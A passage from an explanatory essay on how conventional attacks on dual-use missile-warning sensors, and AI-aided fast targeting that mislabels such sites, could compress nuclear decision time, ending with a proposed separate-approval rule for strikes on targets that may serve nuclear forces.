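A conventional war can also force leaders to decide as quickly as a nuclear warning would, because many sensors and communications links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American missile-warning satellites would detect a Russian nuclear missile, but they also detect conventional missiles and help interceptors find them. An enemy fighting a conventional war would therefore have an ordinary military reason to disable the satellites. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, called this problem entanglement in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) and warned that the United States might interpret such an attack as preparation for a nuclear one.

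Losing the satellites would also directly reduce decision time. The staff in the long-range example would have to wait for ground radars. On Marsh's figures, detection could take ten minutes instead of one, which would leave the President six minutes to decide instead of 15. A two-minute output check would reduce that to four. The check would also be less likely to expose a false alarm, because the staff would have lost one of the two kinds of sensor they compare. These effects would occur even if the attacker had never considered using nuclear weapons.

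Leaders might then feel time pressure even before anyone launches a nuclear missile. If an enemy is destroying command centers one by one, the President may fear losing the ability to order a nuclear strike by the next day. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks, including non-nuclear attacks, on its nuclear command or warning systems. Russia's published 2020 doctrine had a similar condition for attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

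In at least one real case, in May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is somewhat reassuring, but Russia had other radars and no particular reason to think that Ukraine was clearing the way for an American first strike. It would have much more reason to fear one if it lost several radars during a war with the United States.

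Fast targeting makes it easier to start such an attack by accident. According to Klare, the United States hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defense targets in Iran in 38 days. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so none of these targets served a nuclear force. In a war with China or Russia, a list of that size could easily include a command post that also controls nuclear missiles, or a radar that also watches for them. If the database labeled the radar only as air defense, an AI aid could recommend striking it on the first day, just as Maven included the school at Minab under its old label.

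A standing rule could require separate approval to strike any target that might serve nuclear forces. Analysts could list most of these targets in peacetime, so during a war the rule would delay only strikes on them, perhaps by a few hours. Some of the delays would put American aircraft at risk, because a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces might be guiding interceptors against them in the meantime. But the rival's leaders would keep the sensors they need to recognize a false alarm, and would have less reason to decide within minutes whether to launch at the United States.
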